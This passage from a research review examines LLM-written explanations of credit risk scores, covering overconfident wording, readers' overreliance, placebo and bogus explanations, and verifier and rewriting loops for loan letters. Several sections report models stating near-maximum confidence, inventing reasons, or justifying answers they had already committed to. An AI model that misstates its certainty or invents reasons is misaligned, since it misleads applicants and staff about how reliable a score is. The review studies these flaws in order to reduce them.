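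Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the explanations sounded too sure. One is that developers train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already committed to an answer may produce text that supports it. This resembles language models' tendency to justify a refusal.

The results do not transfer directly to a loan letter, because the language model that writes the letter did not calculate the 34%. Its internal confidence is therefore not evidence of how reliable the risk score is. The model may assign a very high probability to writing "34%" simply because the figure is in the prompt. If a bank added "we are sure" whenever the language model was confident, the phrase would only reflect how easily the model could copy the figure.

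The readers' behaviour is more likely to carry over to loan applicants. An applicant who sees only the text may also take its length and tone as signs that the score is reliable, so a letter with six fluent reasons could seem better founded than one with two. Matching the wording to the uncertainty in the score could help too, but the bank itself would have to measure that uncertainty and include it in the prompt, for example by stating that only 50 similar borrowers are on record. It would also have to separate the uncertainty from the probability, because a score of 34% can be very well established, and "I am not sure" would then be the wrong phrase.

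### Overconfident wording and attempts to correct it

Language models also tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models reported nearly the maximum confidence whether or not their answers were correct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) puts the average stated confidence at 94%. According to the same paper, Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, and so rarely use words such as "possibly". The paper also cites research which found that models are less likely to explain a probability when the situation is more serious or the user sounds anxious. A refused applicant who asks about her score could well be anxious, and so might get less explanation of it than a calmer person would.

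*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence in a task closer to explaining a risk score. Three language models answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Of 12,000 answers, 131 contained clinically significant misinformation. Grok rated its confidence at 8 or higher for all of its dangerous answers, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%.

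The models also did worse on questions about diagnostic confidence (82.3% of answers were accurate and complete) than on questions about medical terms (98.1%). This may be the more relevant result for a bank, because the uncertainty in both radiology reports and credit scores comes from outside the language model. All three models are older than those now in use, and a language model judged most of the answers, although its ratings agreed with specialists' ratings in 90.5% of the cases the specialists checked.

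Developers have started to train models to hedge more accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method that continues a model's training so that its cautious phrases better match its actual uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts an answer's wording to fit a measured level of confidence, and reports better results than prompting alone. This method can work with different confidence signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its words. This is useful for a bank, which would need to supply a signal about the risk score rather than the language model. But a model trained only to express its own uncertainty could still describe a poorly calibrated score without hedging.

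### Why a correct percentage is not enough

Rank, sign and value accuracy don't reward a text for expressing uncertainty, because the attribution contains no margins of error. "The length of your loan counted most" gets full marks even if savings were almost tied with it. "The length of your loan and your savings counted about equally" is more informative but doesn't state a rank, so depending on how the extractor processes it, the two entries are either left out of the calculation or may count as errors. Explingo's Grader also deducts points for length, so a sentence about the limits of the risk score could lower the total.

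Even a correctly copied probability can be unclear. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter to the applicant with a 70% score attributes the refusal to "a 70% likelihood of credit risk". This phrase does not explain what would happen in 70% of cases, since "credit risk" could mean a default, a late payment or just a chance of either.

The 70% may also be too high. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained their models with balanced class weights, a setting that gives the rarer outcome as much influence as the more common one. German Credit contains 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, so each bad loan counts as much as 2.33 good ones. Suppose that a model would give perfectly calibrated scores without this setting, and that an applicant's true risk is 50%. The odds of default are then 1 to 1, and the weighting raises them to 2.33 to 1:

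$$\frac{0.50}{0.50}\times\frac{700}{300}\approx2.33,\qquad\frac{2.33}{1+2.33}\approx0.70$$

The model would give this applicant a score of 70%. The actual distortion in a random forest's scores depends on how its trees are built. The researchers report the model's accuracy and AUC, but neither measures calibration. They were testing whether the texts matched the model's output, so calibration did not matter for their question. It could matter a great deal to the applicant, because a letter could copy the score exactly and still overstate her risk by 20 percentage points.

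## What explanations do to readers' understanding, confidence and decisions

A letter's accuracy does not determine whether its reader understands it or is satisfied with it. Researchers studying how explanations affect people have measured several outcomes that are easy to mix up. The table applies each of them to the letter about the invented applicant's score of 0.34.

| Outcome | What a researcher would measure |
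|---|---|
| Preference | Whether she likes the letter better than a chart of SHAP values |
| Felt understanding | Whether she agrees with "I understand how the model works" |
| Tested understanding | Whether she can pick out the feature that counted most |
| Trust | Whether she agrees with "I trust this prediction" |
| Reliance | Whether she, or a loan officer, goes along with the model |
| Correct reliance | Whether they go along with it when it is right and question it when it is wrong |

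A letter that wrongly listed an applicant's missing checking account as a factor against her could do well on every measure except tested understanding and correct reliance. Those two are also the hardest to measure, because the researcher has to know how the model works and when it is wrong.

### What readers like and find convincing

Martens and colleagues, who introduced XAIstories, ran four surveys. In one, 66 lay readers saw a description of a dataset's features and a story GPT-4 wrote about one prediction. The readers found the story a convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases. About 92% said the stories were easy to interpret, and about the same share said they would like to use them.

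These readers did not see the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether a story sounded right. A further 36 data scientists did see them, and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% of these experts said the stories made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% predicted that the stories would do this for a general audience.

Another survey, by Martens and colleagues, gives some idea of how much a convincing explanation depends on the facts behind it. They showed 82 people images that a classifier had got wrong, such as a lighthouse classified as a missile. Participants wrote their own explanation of the mistake, then compared it with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4's prompt named the part of the image that had led to the mistake (a cloud, in the lighthouse image), 75.4% found its explanation at least as convincing as their own. When the prompt left this out and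 GPT-4 had to guess, 66.8% still did.

### Felt understanding

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether adding text to a chart makes people feel they understand a model better. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts, each from a different scenario, such as credit risk, heart attacks or faulty circuit boards. The charts came from SHAP, LIME and three other methods. Everyone rated each chart twice on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once on its own and once with an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background information.

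| Statement | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| I trust the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

A gain of 0.35 is equivalent to about one rating in three rising by one step, for example from "neutral" to "agree". Self-rated understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and people who seldom used such charts gained the most. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts written by GPT-4o gave slightly larger gains, so the result does not depend on one language model.

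However, the texts also added information that was not in the charts. The prompt for the language model called for "any relevant accuracy improvements" and an ending on how the chart helps real users, with "fewer false positives" as one of the examples. The text about circuit boards included the claim that such charts had raised the share of defects that inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. This gives readers a reason to trust the prediction even if they can't read the chart. People who saw only the chart did not get these figures. The circuit board scenario also produced the largest gain in felt understanding of the seven scenarios, at 0.53 points.

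Truss and colleagues did not compare trust with whether the predictions were right, so the 0.26 gain in trust could be an improvement or a step towards overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. They also did not test whether participants could answer questions about the charts. In their analysis, nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding. They acknowledge that the text could have helped people understand the chart, or could have sounded logical and given them the illusion of understanding it.

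The second account is harder to dismiss because people spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, even though each text had six parts. That difference could be due to chance. Participants may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart. Of the 128, 53 failed at least one of three checks on attention and honesty, but the results for the other 75 were much the same.

In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people also said they understood a SHAP chart better with a generic text beside it, and better still with a text tailored to the context. Experts, who could already read the chart, gained little from the tailoring.

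### Tested understanding

The best evidence that text helps lay people understand a score comes from the last of the XAIstories surveys. Its 68 participants took the role of a bank employee and answered four kinds of question about credit assessments, once with a GPT-4 story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
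| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |
| Decide on the loan (share who agreed with the model) | 44% | 44% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The third could be due to chance. The last task has no correct answer, so it measures agreement with the model. The stories therefore improved understanding without making people more likely to agree with the model, which is evidence that they do more than persuade.

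Participants took about 11% longer with the stories. More time on a story was associated with more correct answers, while more time on a chart was associated with lower confidence and no reliable gain in accuracy, perhaps because people struggled to read the chart.

Each of the survey's eight questions was about a different applicant, so some of the cases with stories may have been easier. Martens and colleagues also did not include plain template sentences such as "The length of your loan raised your predicted risk the most", which might have worked as well as the stories.

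Better understanding also does not prevent overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational one, delivered through a chat interface. People who used the chat interface understood the model better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly relied on it too much. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works.

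### Whether people follow wrong answers

Researchers can measure overreliance only in cases where they know the AI is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

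| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones even without an explanation. Explanations raised agreement with both. Participants rated the justification almost the same when the answer was wrong (5.51 out of 7) as when it was right (5.52).

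Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, 71% of those who received a right answer and 65% of those who received a wrong one wanted to ask one. With an explanation, 28% did in both cases. This could matter more than trust for a refused applicant, because asking the bank a question often reveals a mistake in a file.

Sources had a better effect. They raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open any. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to a general lending guide might help a loan applicant less, because the guide could support a false reason.

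In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plan these contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. A loan letter can state a feature's effect backwards without contradicting itself, and then the reader gets no such warning.

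Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for the participants to solve. Again, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Explanations that argued for the answer raised the share of answers people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not informative, although acceptance rose more for right answers (from 61% to 75%) than for wrong ones (from about 54% to 58%). Of the answers accepted by the group without explanations, 47.3% were wrong, the highest share of any group, compared with 43.9% for the group with one-sided explanations. When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, people accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few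 points mean little.

The explanations in both experiments were arguments about whether an answer was correct, but a loan letter describes how a model reached a score. The closest human experiment to the loan letter case is *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), in which 283 people predicted which students at a Portuguese university would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw the student's record, made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how much each feature had contributed, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

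When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5, compared with no explanation. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, about 74% would switch with the text. A bar chart with the same information multiplied the odds by 4.9. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for text could be anywhere from 2 to 22. Experience with AI greatly weakened the effect of text.

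| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all formats | 48% | 34% |
| Shown text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Shown text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |

People without AI experience who read the text followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell the two apart. The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the researchers report the percentages for the two smaller groups without a formal test. They also collected the data for the text and the bar chart in a second round, using a different AI from the one that advised the highlighting and no-explanation groups in the first. Some of the difference between text and no explanation may therefore come from differences in the AIs' suggestions.

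Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the second choice, and 87% missed an instruction that the researchers hid in an explanation to check their attention. Few people had a reason to look at that explanation, though, because it belonged to the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, while always following the AI would have given about 73%.

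The people who most need to check an AI's advice may be the least likely to do so. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often and looked at the underlying evidence less. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers from retrieval systems, found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

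### Explanations without real reasons

Researchers use placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information, to test whether people respond to explanations because of the information in them. If they do, a placebo should have no effect. For example, a bank might write, "Your score is 34% because our model calculated it from the details in your application."

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebo explanations with useful ones in a puzzle task. Both groups were about equally satisfied, but the people with useful explanations scored significantly higher, a difference that would not have been visible in a satisfaction survey. The placebo group was not significantly more satisfied than a group without any explanation, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a placebo explanation to none.

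*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with varying results on trust. In one, placebo explanations changed people's trust in a system for healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, placebo explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. The second result could apply to a bank's refusal letter, since the applicant may well assume that a person wrote it.

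A bogus explanation goes further than a placebo by giving specific reasons that have no connection to the model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Forty participants also saw explanations, each written by ChatGPT around a randomly chosen line of the song's lyrics. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI supposedly had access only to the artist, country and lyrics.

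Seven of the 40 people who read the bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only the predictions. Yet those who read the explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI (−0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2). Neither difference is statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also taken longer and done better before seeing any AI output, so its members may have had more reason to keep their first choices. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible, and nobody pointed out that the AI could not have had access to some of the details.

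### Five tasks with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments in *Quality Without Usefulness*, including a placebo test of explanations that language models write from SHAP values. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also took the place of lay readers in all five experiments.

The explanations were about weekly electricity forecasts for one French household. The researchers had used the same setting in an earlier study of 660 texts, where such explanations got high ratings. This time they asked whether the texts helped a reader do something, and collected 2,730 judgments on 60 weeks. The LLM judges also saw the input data and the forecast in every experiment, and the SHAP values in the comparisons below.

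| Task | Judgments | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 720 | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo added | 600 | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if important inputs changed | 360 | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Study five past weeks, then estimate the error for a new one | 330 | 36.4% | 40.5% |
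| Say whether a forecast is reliable: ordinary weeks | 720 in total | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Say whether a forecast is reliable: manipulated weeks | (as above) | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the first four tasks, the differences between judgments with and without text could be due to chance, but this does not prove that the texts were useless. In the first task, accuracy was 42% without text, and the researchers' margin of error allows for anything from roughly 25% to roughly 51% with it. In the other three tasks, the results slightly favoured the texts. The "without text" rows of the first two tasks contain the same information, yet their scores differ by more than three points.

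The error estimates were also poor throughout. Judges chose among four sizes of error, and the second smallest was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks. A judge that always gave this answer would have scored 48%, better than any result in the first two rows. Explaining a forecast may not help much with this question, because SHAP values show what moved the forecast but don't measure its error.

As a placebo, the researchers gave judges a text about a different week. Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was statistically significant for the right text and just short of significance for the placebo, and confidence did not differ detectably between the two texts. The researchers conclude that having a text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is suggestive, but the effect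 is about a tenth of a point. In the first task, adding a text to the SHAP values and accuracy figures raised confidence by a similar amount, which could be chance. Numbers can raise confidence too, since adding those values and figures had raised it from 3.33 to 3.81.

The clearest result comes from the last task, which tested whether judges could recognise an unreliable forecast. The researchers made a second version of each week by replacing the household's recent consumption with figures that did not fit the season, too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. Forecasts for such out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the cases the model learned from, are unreliable. The software then calculated new SHAP values, and the language models wrote new explanations. Judges recognised the forecast as unreliable in 36 of 120 judgments (30%) without an explanation and 36 of 240 (15%) with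 one. If the explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

The explanations correctly reported which inputs had moved the forecast, but did not point out that those inputs made no sense for the time of year. Similarly, if a clerk entered a 48-month loan as 480 months, a letter saying "The length of your loan, 480 months, counted most against you" would match the SHAP values perfectly but present a typing error as a reason.

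Part of the effect may be that the texts made the judges less suspicious in general. The judges already called almost everything reliable, and did so even more often with the texts. For ordinary weeks, false alarms fell from 5% of judgments to under 2%, which looks like an improvement but may reflect the same loss of suspicion.

Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more easily swayed by fluent text than language models are, but they did not test any people. A language model's confidence is a number it generates on request, and it may not behave like a person's feeling of certainty. The study used data from only one household, corrupted in one way, and its models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current ones. A newer model might notice that the figures don't fit the season, whether it is reading the text or writing it.

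### Whether the results conflict

Some of these results seem to contradict each other because a text that is essential for one reader can be redundant for another. Stories greatly improved lay people's answers in the XAIstories survey, where participants had either the story or a chart that many of them could not read. Lukassen and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, but their judges already had the SHAP values and could process them, so the text mostly repeated what they had. The experts in *ContextualSHAP*, who gained little, were in the same position as the judges.

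Truss and colleagues report gains in felt understanding and trust, while other experiments found increases in overreliance. These results are compatible, because a text that makes every prediction seem more credible would produce both. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raised confidence without helping readers to spot mistakes. The findings on behaviour do conflict. Text swayed people strongly in the drop-out study and hardly at all in the Eurovision study, although both came from the same research group and asked for a first choice before showing the AI's. This may be because people feel surer of their taste in songs than of their ability to judge a student's record, or because a small study could easily miss an effect.

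The strongest evidence for explanations is that 84% of people could summarise the reasons for a credit assessment after reading a story. These people did not become more likely to agree with the model, and someone who cannot read the chart has no other way to learn the reasons. Greater reliance on a model can also improve decisions. If an AI were right 76% of the time, like the German Credit model of Van den Bulck and colleagues, and people responded as they did to Theta, they would be right about 56% of the time without explanations and about 64% with them. But people who ignored the explanations and always agreed would be right 76% of the time, so the improvement comes from agreeing more often and does not require understanding.

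Explanations have also improved decisions in some studies. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations raised people's performance on average, and the circuit board inspectors caught more defects when they had charts showing them where to look. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments with the opposite result, including one in which explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and the human and AI together did no better. One account of the difference, from Chen and colleagues (cited in the Eurovision study), is that an explanation helps only if the reader knows something that can expose a mistake. Inspectors can look at the board, but the participants who read about Brazil or about strangers' exam results mostly had nothing to compare the explanation with.

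A refused applicant can check only some of what the letter tells her. She cannot tell whether 34% is the right figure for people like her, and a fluent letter could easily persuade her that it is. But she knows the length of the loan she requested and would spot "480 months" at once, while a loan officer with a hundred files might not. None of these experiments gave people a letter about their own application with a mistake in it.

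## Checks and designs that reduce errors and overconfidence

Applicants can check little of a letter themselves, so the bank has to catch most errors before sending it. The bank can limit what the language model writes, check the finished text, change how the page presents the score, and test the letter with readers.

### Fixed sentences

The bank can state the score, the direction of each effect and the order of importance without a language model. For almost no cost per letter, a program can fill in a fixed sentence such as "The length of your loan raised your predicted risk the most, by nine percentage points." The program picks "raised" or "lowered" from the sign of the SHAP value, so it can't reverse the direction of an effect to fit common sense.

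A mistake in a template's wording appears in every letter that uses it. Cedro and Martens print a template-based explanation for an applicant whom the model rated a good credit risk. It says that the amount of credit "has a positive influence on the prediction". Most readers would conclude that the amount helped the applicant. According to the two Explingo texts printed beside it, however, the amount made a "bad" rating more likely. The wording "raised your predicted risk" avoids this confusion because it names the outcome.

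A language model could make such a letter less monotonous by writing only the words between the fixed facts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) lists this arrangement among thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. The model writes a sentence with a gap for the value, a rule checks that the gap is empty, and a program fills it in. For the loan applicant, the model might write, "Having no checking account [DIRECTION] your estimated risk by [POINTS]."

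The words around the gap can still mislead readers. "Unfortunately, having no checking account lowered your estimated risk" contains the right fact, but "unfortunately" makes it confusing. Handschuh and colleagues also describe a check that a reply contains a required word. If the word were "refused", "we have not refused your loan" would pass. No study of risk scores appears to compare constrained and free writing directly, so the benefit for loan letters is plausible but unmeasured.

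### Less information in the prompt

Explaining fewer features makes the order of importance easier to get right. A study by He and Martens compared 100 explanations of four features with 100 explanations of eight. Rank accuracy was 91% with four features and 75% with eight, while sign accuracy (whether the direction of a feature's effect was stated correctly) was 96% in both cases. Longer explanations would still contain more sign errors because they make more statements. If each error fell in a different explanation, about one in six explanations of four features would contain a wrong direction, compared with about one in three explanations of eight.

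But short lists leave out more. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, the top four features accounted for an average of 72% of an applicant's total attribution, counting both increases and decreases. Their model relied heavily on a loan grade that the lender had based partly on earlier defaults, while the default record itself ranked 16th of 17 features. A letter listing the main features would therefore mention the grade but not the defaults behind it. It would describe the model accurately but would not help someone whose default record is wrong.

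A short list of features does not prevent reversed signs either. The small language model that reversed three directions in this study received only four main features, but its prompt also contained the applicant's full profile and two other lists of features. One of the three features it got wrong, age, was not among the main four. A bank should leave anything the letter doesn't need out of the prompt, including sex and race. However, Van den Bulck and colleagues found that withholding sex and race mostly removes differences between groups in tone and detail, not in accuracy.

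### Checking and rewriting the text

Software can compare the claims in a draft explanation with the attribution and return any errors for rewriting. In March 2026, He and Martens tested such a system with up to four agents, each a language model or program with a single task. The table shows how the agents would handle a letter that is wrong about the applicant's checking account.

| Agent | Task | Output for the loan letter |
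|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Writes and rewrites the text | "Having no checking account raised your risk" |
| Faithful Evaluator | Extracts each rank, sign and value, which a program compares with the SHAP table | The checking account has an error in its sign |
| Faithful Critic | Looks up the correct entry and gives an instruction | Change the effect from raising to lowering the risk |
| Coherence Agent | Suggests improvements to the flow, without seeing the SHAP table | Group this factor with the other problems |

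Every version of the system included the Narrator and the Evaluator. The Critic was optional, and was either a plain program or a form that used a language model to summarise the program's instructions. The Coherence Agent could be added to either form of the Critic.

The researchers took 20 cases from each of five datasets, on German loans, school exams, football awards, diabetes and strokes. An older language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the 100 starting texts, each covering four features. It did this four times, and the researchers kept the least accurate set as round 0 to leave room for improvement. The system then rewrote these texts in rounds 1 and 2. When it ran without the Coherence Agent, it stopped early for any text in which the Evaluator found no errors.

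With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all the roles, the number of texts with reported errors changed as follows:

| Agents besides the Narrator and Evaluator | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic (program) | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Critic (with language model) | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Critic (program) and Coherence Agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Critic (with language model) and Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |

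In the simplest version, rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100% and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%. The Coherence Agent undid most of the gain, largely by moving features out of order to improve the flow.

The simplest version was not the best for every language model. "There is an error in the sign" does not include the right answer, so the Narrator has to find it in the original prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 often failed to do so and left 14 texts with reported errors, compared with 5 when the Critic with a language model supplied the corrections. The program-based Critic gave the most consistent results across the five language models:

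| Language model | Rank, before and after | Sign, before and after | Value, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% → 96.0% | 95.7% → 99.7% | 99.0% → 99.7% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 96.8% | 96.3% → 100% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7% → 98.0% | 95.2% → 99.0% | 99.0% → 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.2% → 97.8% | 96.0% → 98.0% | 99.2% → 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% → 93.0% | 94.0% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |

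All five language models started from the same texts, but their starting scores differ because each model also acted as its own Evaluator, and some misread more than others. These misreadings limited what the loop could achieve. When the researchers allowed nine rewrites instead of two, most models stopped improving after the second, and most of the errors still reported at the end were the Evaluator's own mistakes. A majority vote among five Evaluators helped most models but sometimes made DeepSeek-V3.2 worse, because it read difficult texts better than the models that outvoted it.

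The final scores are also somewhat inflated, because the Evaluator that guided the rewriting also measured the result. The researchers reviewed the texts it flagged but not the ones it passed, so an error it missed would count as a success. The scoring formula treats a missing value as correct, so replacing a wrong number with "many" would raise the score.

In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, the Verifier, to accept or reject each explanation as a whole. They judged 209 of 940 explanations by gpt-oss-20b to be faulty. With Qwen3-30B as the Verifier, the system blocked 164 of these according to the paper's text, or 182 according to its table. With DeepSeek-R1-14B it blocked only 9, so a bank that picked the wrong Verifier would let almost all faulty explanations through.

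When the Verifier rejected a text, it returned its reasons and the first model tried again. Almost all of the 65 faulty texts in this part of the study eventually passed, but the Verifier's approval was the only measure of success. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that each explanation takes five to seven calls to a language model, or about three minutes, which is fast enough for a letter but slow for a live chat. Their explanations of tabular data described which features matter across a whole dataset, not why one person got a score, so the results are weak evidence about sign errors in individual letters.

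A bank also needs a plan for texts that never pass its checks. Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically whether every feature in the text was on the supplied list, each feature's stated direction is right, and the most important feature is included. The faulty letter in their study would have failed all three checks. They recommend sending a fixed template when a text fails, though they did not test this procedure. Explingo's Grader can also withhold a low-scoring text, but Zytek and colleagues would then show the original chart, which many lay readers cannot interpret. Writing and grading a text with Explingo costs about 0.4 US cents.

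### Why reasons and overconfidence survive the loop

The loop in the agent-based study has nothing to check a reason against, and the Narrator has instructions to change only the parts of the text that the feedback mentions. An invented reason can therefore remain in the text through every round.

He and Martens print two rewritten versions of a text about a football team. The Evaluator misread the ranks in one, which says the team's fouls suggest a lack of discipline that may have disrupted its rhythm. It read the ranks correctly in the other, which keeps this speculation and adds that the fouls may have "created an unfavorable impression". Another text, about a pupil whose perfect attendance had slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing, suggested that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The Coherence Agent proposed stating outright instead that the model associates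 zero absences with such factors. This edit would turn a guess into a claim about the model without changing any rank, sign or value.

The loop can even make a text sound more certain about the order of features. The Evaluator had trouble ranking features described with words such as "slightly" and "minor", so the successful version used phrases such as "second most impactful" instead. Explicit ranks are fine when the contributions clearly differ, but if two were nearly tied, ranking them would raise the reported accuracy while hiding the tie from the reader.

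A stricter check would list every claim in the text and delete any that has no matching entry in the prompt. The Verifier in the two-stage study comes closer, since its instructions include looking for unsupported causes. When the researchers planted errors in good texts, including invented content, Qwen3-30B classified every text correctly with the detailed checking instructions and 93% correctly without them. The published results for naturally occurring errors do not separate invented causes from other faults. For a loan letter, it would be simpler not to ask for reasons.

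### Uncertainty and warnings on the page

A program can add a statement of uncertainty as a separate sentence, so that the language model cannot soften it or leave it out. The bank should first correct any poorly calibrated scores, because careful wording cannot fix them. Pratama and Tseng's model had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice the limit of 0.05 they had set. They name two standard remedies, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which both use cases held back from training to adjust the scores to actual default rates. They also found that changing the inputs by 1% moved the score by almost eight percentage points on average, which an applicant close to the threshold would want to know.

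Another separate message could warn of an out-of-distribution input. Lukassen and colleagues suggest comparing the inputs with limits taken from the training data. A mistyped entry of 480 months, for example, would trigger a warning. They also suggest showing any warning before the explanation, because fluent text made their LLM judges less likely to notice unreliable forecasts.

The limits need care. Suppose the bank has 20 unrelated features and flags any value in the most extreme 2% of its training data. The share of ordinary applicants who would get at least one warning is

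$$1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$$

and readers would soon learn to ignore it. Flagging only the most extreme 0.1% reduces the share to about 2%. But checking features one at a time misses strange combinations. Many of the manipulated figures in the electricity study, for example, could have been normal at another time of year.

A page can also ask readers to think before they see the model's answer. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reported that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. A refused applicant has no decision to make about the loan, so the letter could instead ask her to check the loan length and other details she knows before she reads the reasons.

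| Design | Evidence from people | Untested for risk-score letters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside words | Readers came closer to the intended meaning of phrases in intelligence reports | Frequencies, such as "34 in 100", beside a word in a letter about the reader's own risk |
| Statement of uncertainty | Readers judged chatbot answers better when the wording happened to match the chatbot's confidence | A separate sentence about the reliability of the score |
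| Warning before the explanation | None in the studies of generated explanations | The whole design |
| Thinking first | Lower overreliance in AI-assisted decisions | Asking applicants to check their own details |
| Arguments for and against | Fewer wrong answers accepted in a study with 25 people per group | Arguments for and against a risk score |

Putting numbers in the sentence has the strongest evidence and requires no extra resources. Putting a warning before the explanation has the least evidence, but a bank still has a good reason to calculate the warning, because staff could then check the application before anyone sends a letter.

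### Tests with readers before release

Lukassen and colleagues advise developers to test a system on unusual cases and not to release it based on quality ratings alone. A bank could give lay readers short application files and the letters about them, with errors in some of the letters or scores.

| Case | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The file has 48 months, but the bank calculated the score from 480 | Should the bank rely on this score? | No, it used the wrong loan length |
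| File and score agree | Should the bank rely on this score? | Nothing in the file suggests otherwise |
| A correct letter about a refusal | Which change would bring the risk below the limit? | The one that does so when the bank reruns the model |

The error-free cases are necessary because otherwise a reader who distrusted every score would get full marks. The last question also exposes a reversed sign, because misled readers would probably advise the applicant to open a checking account.

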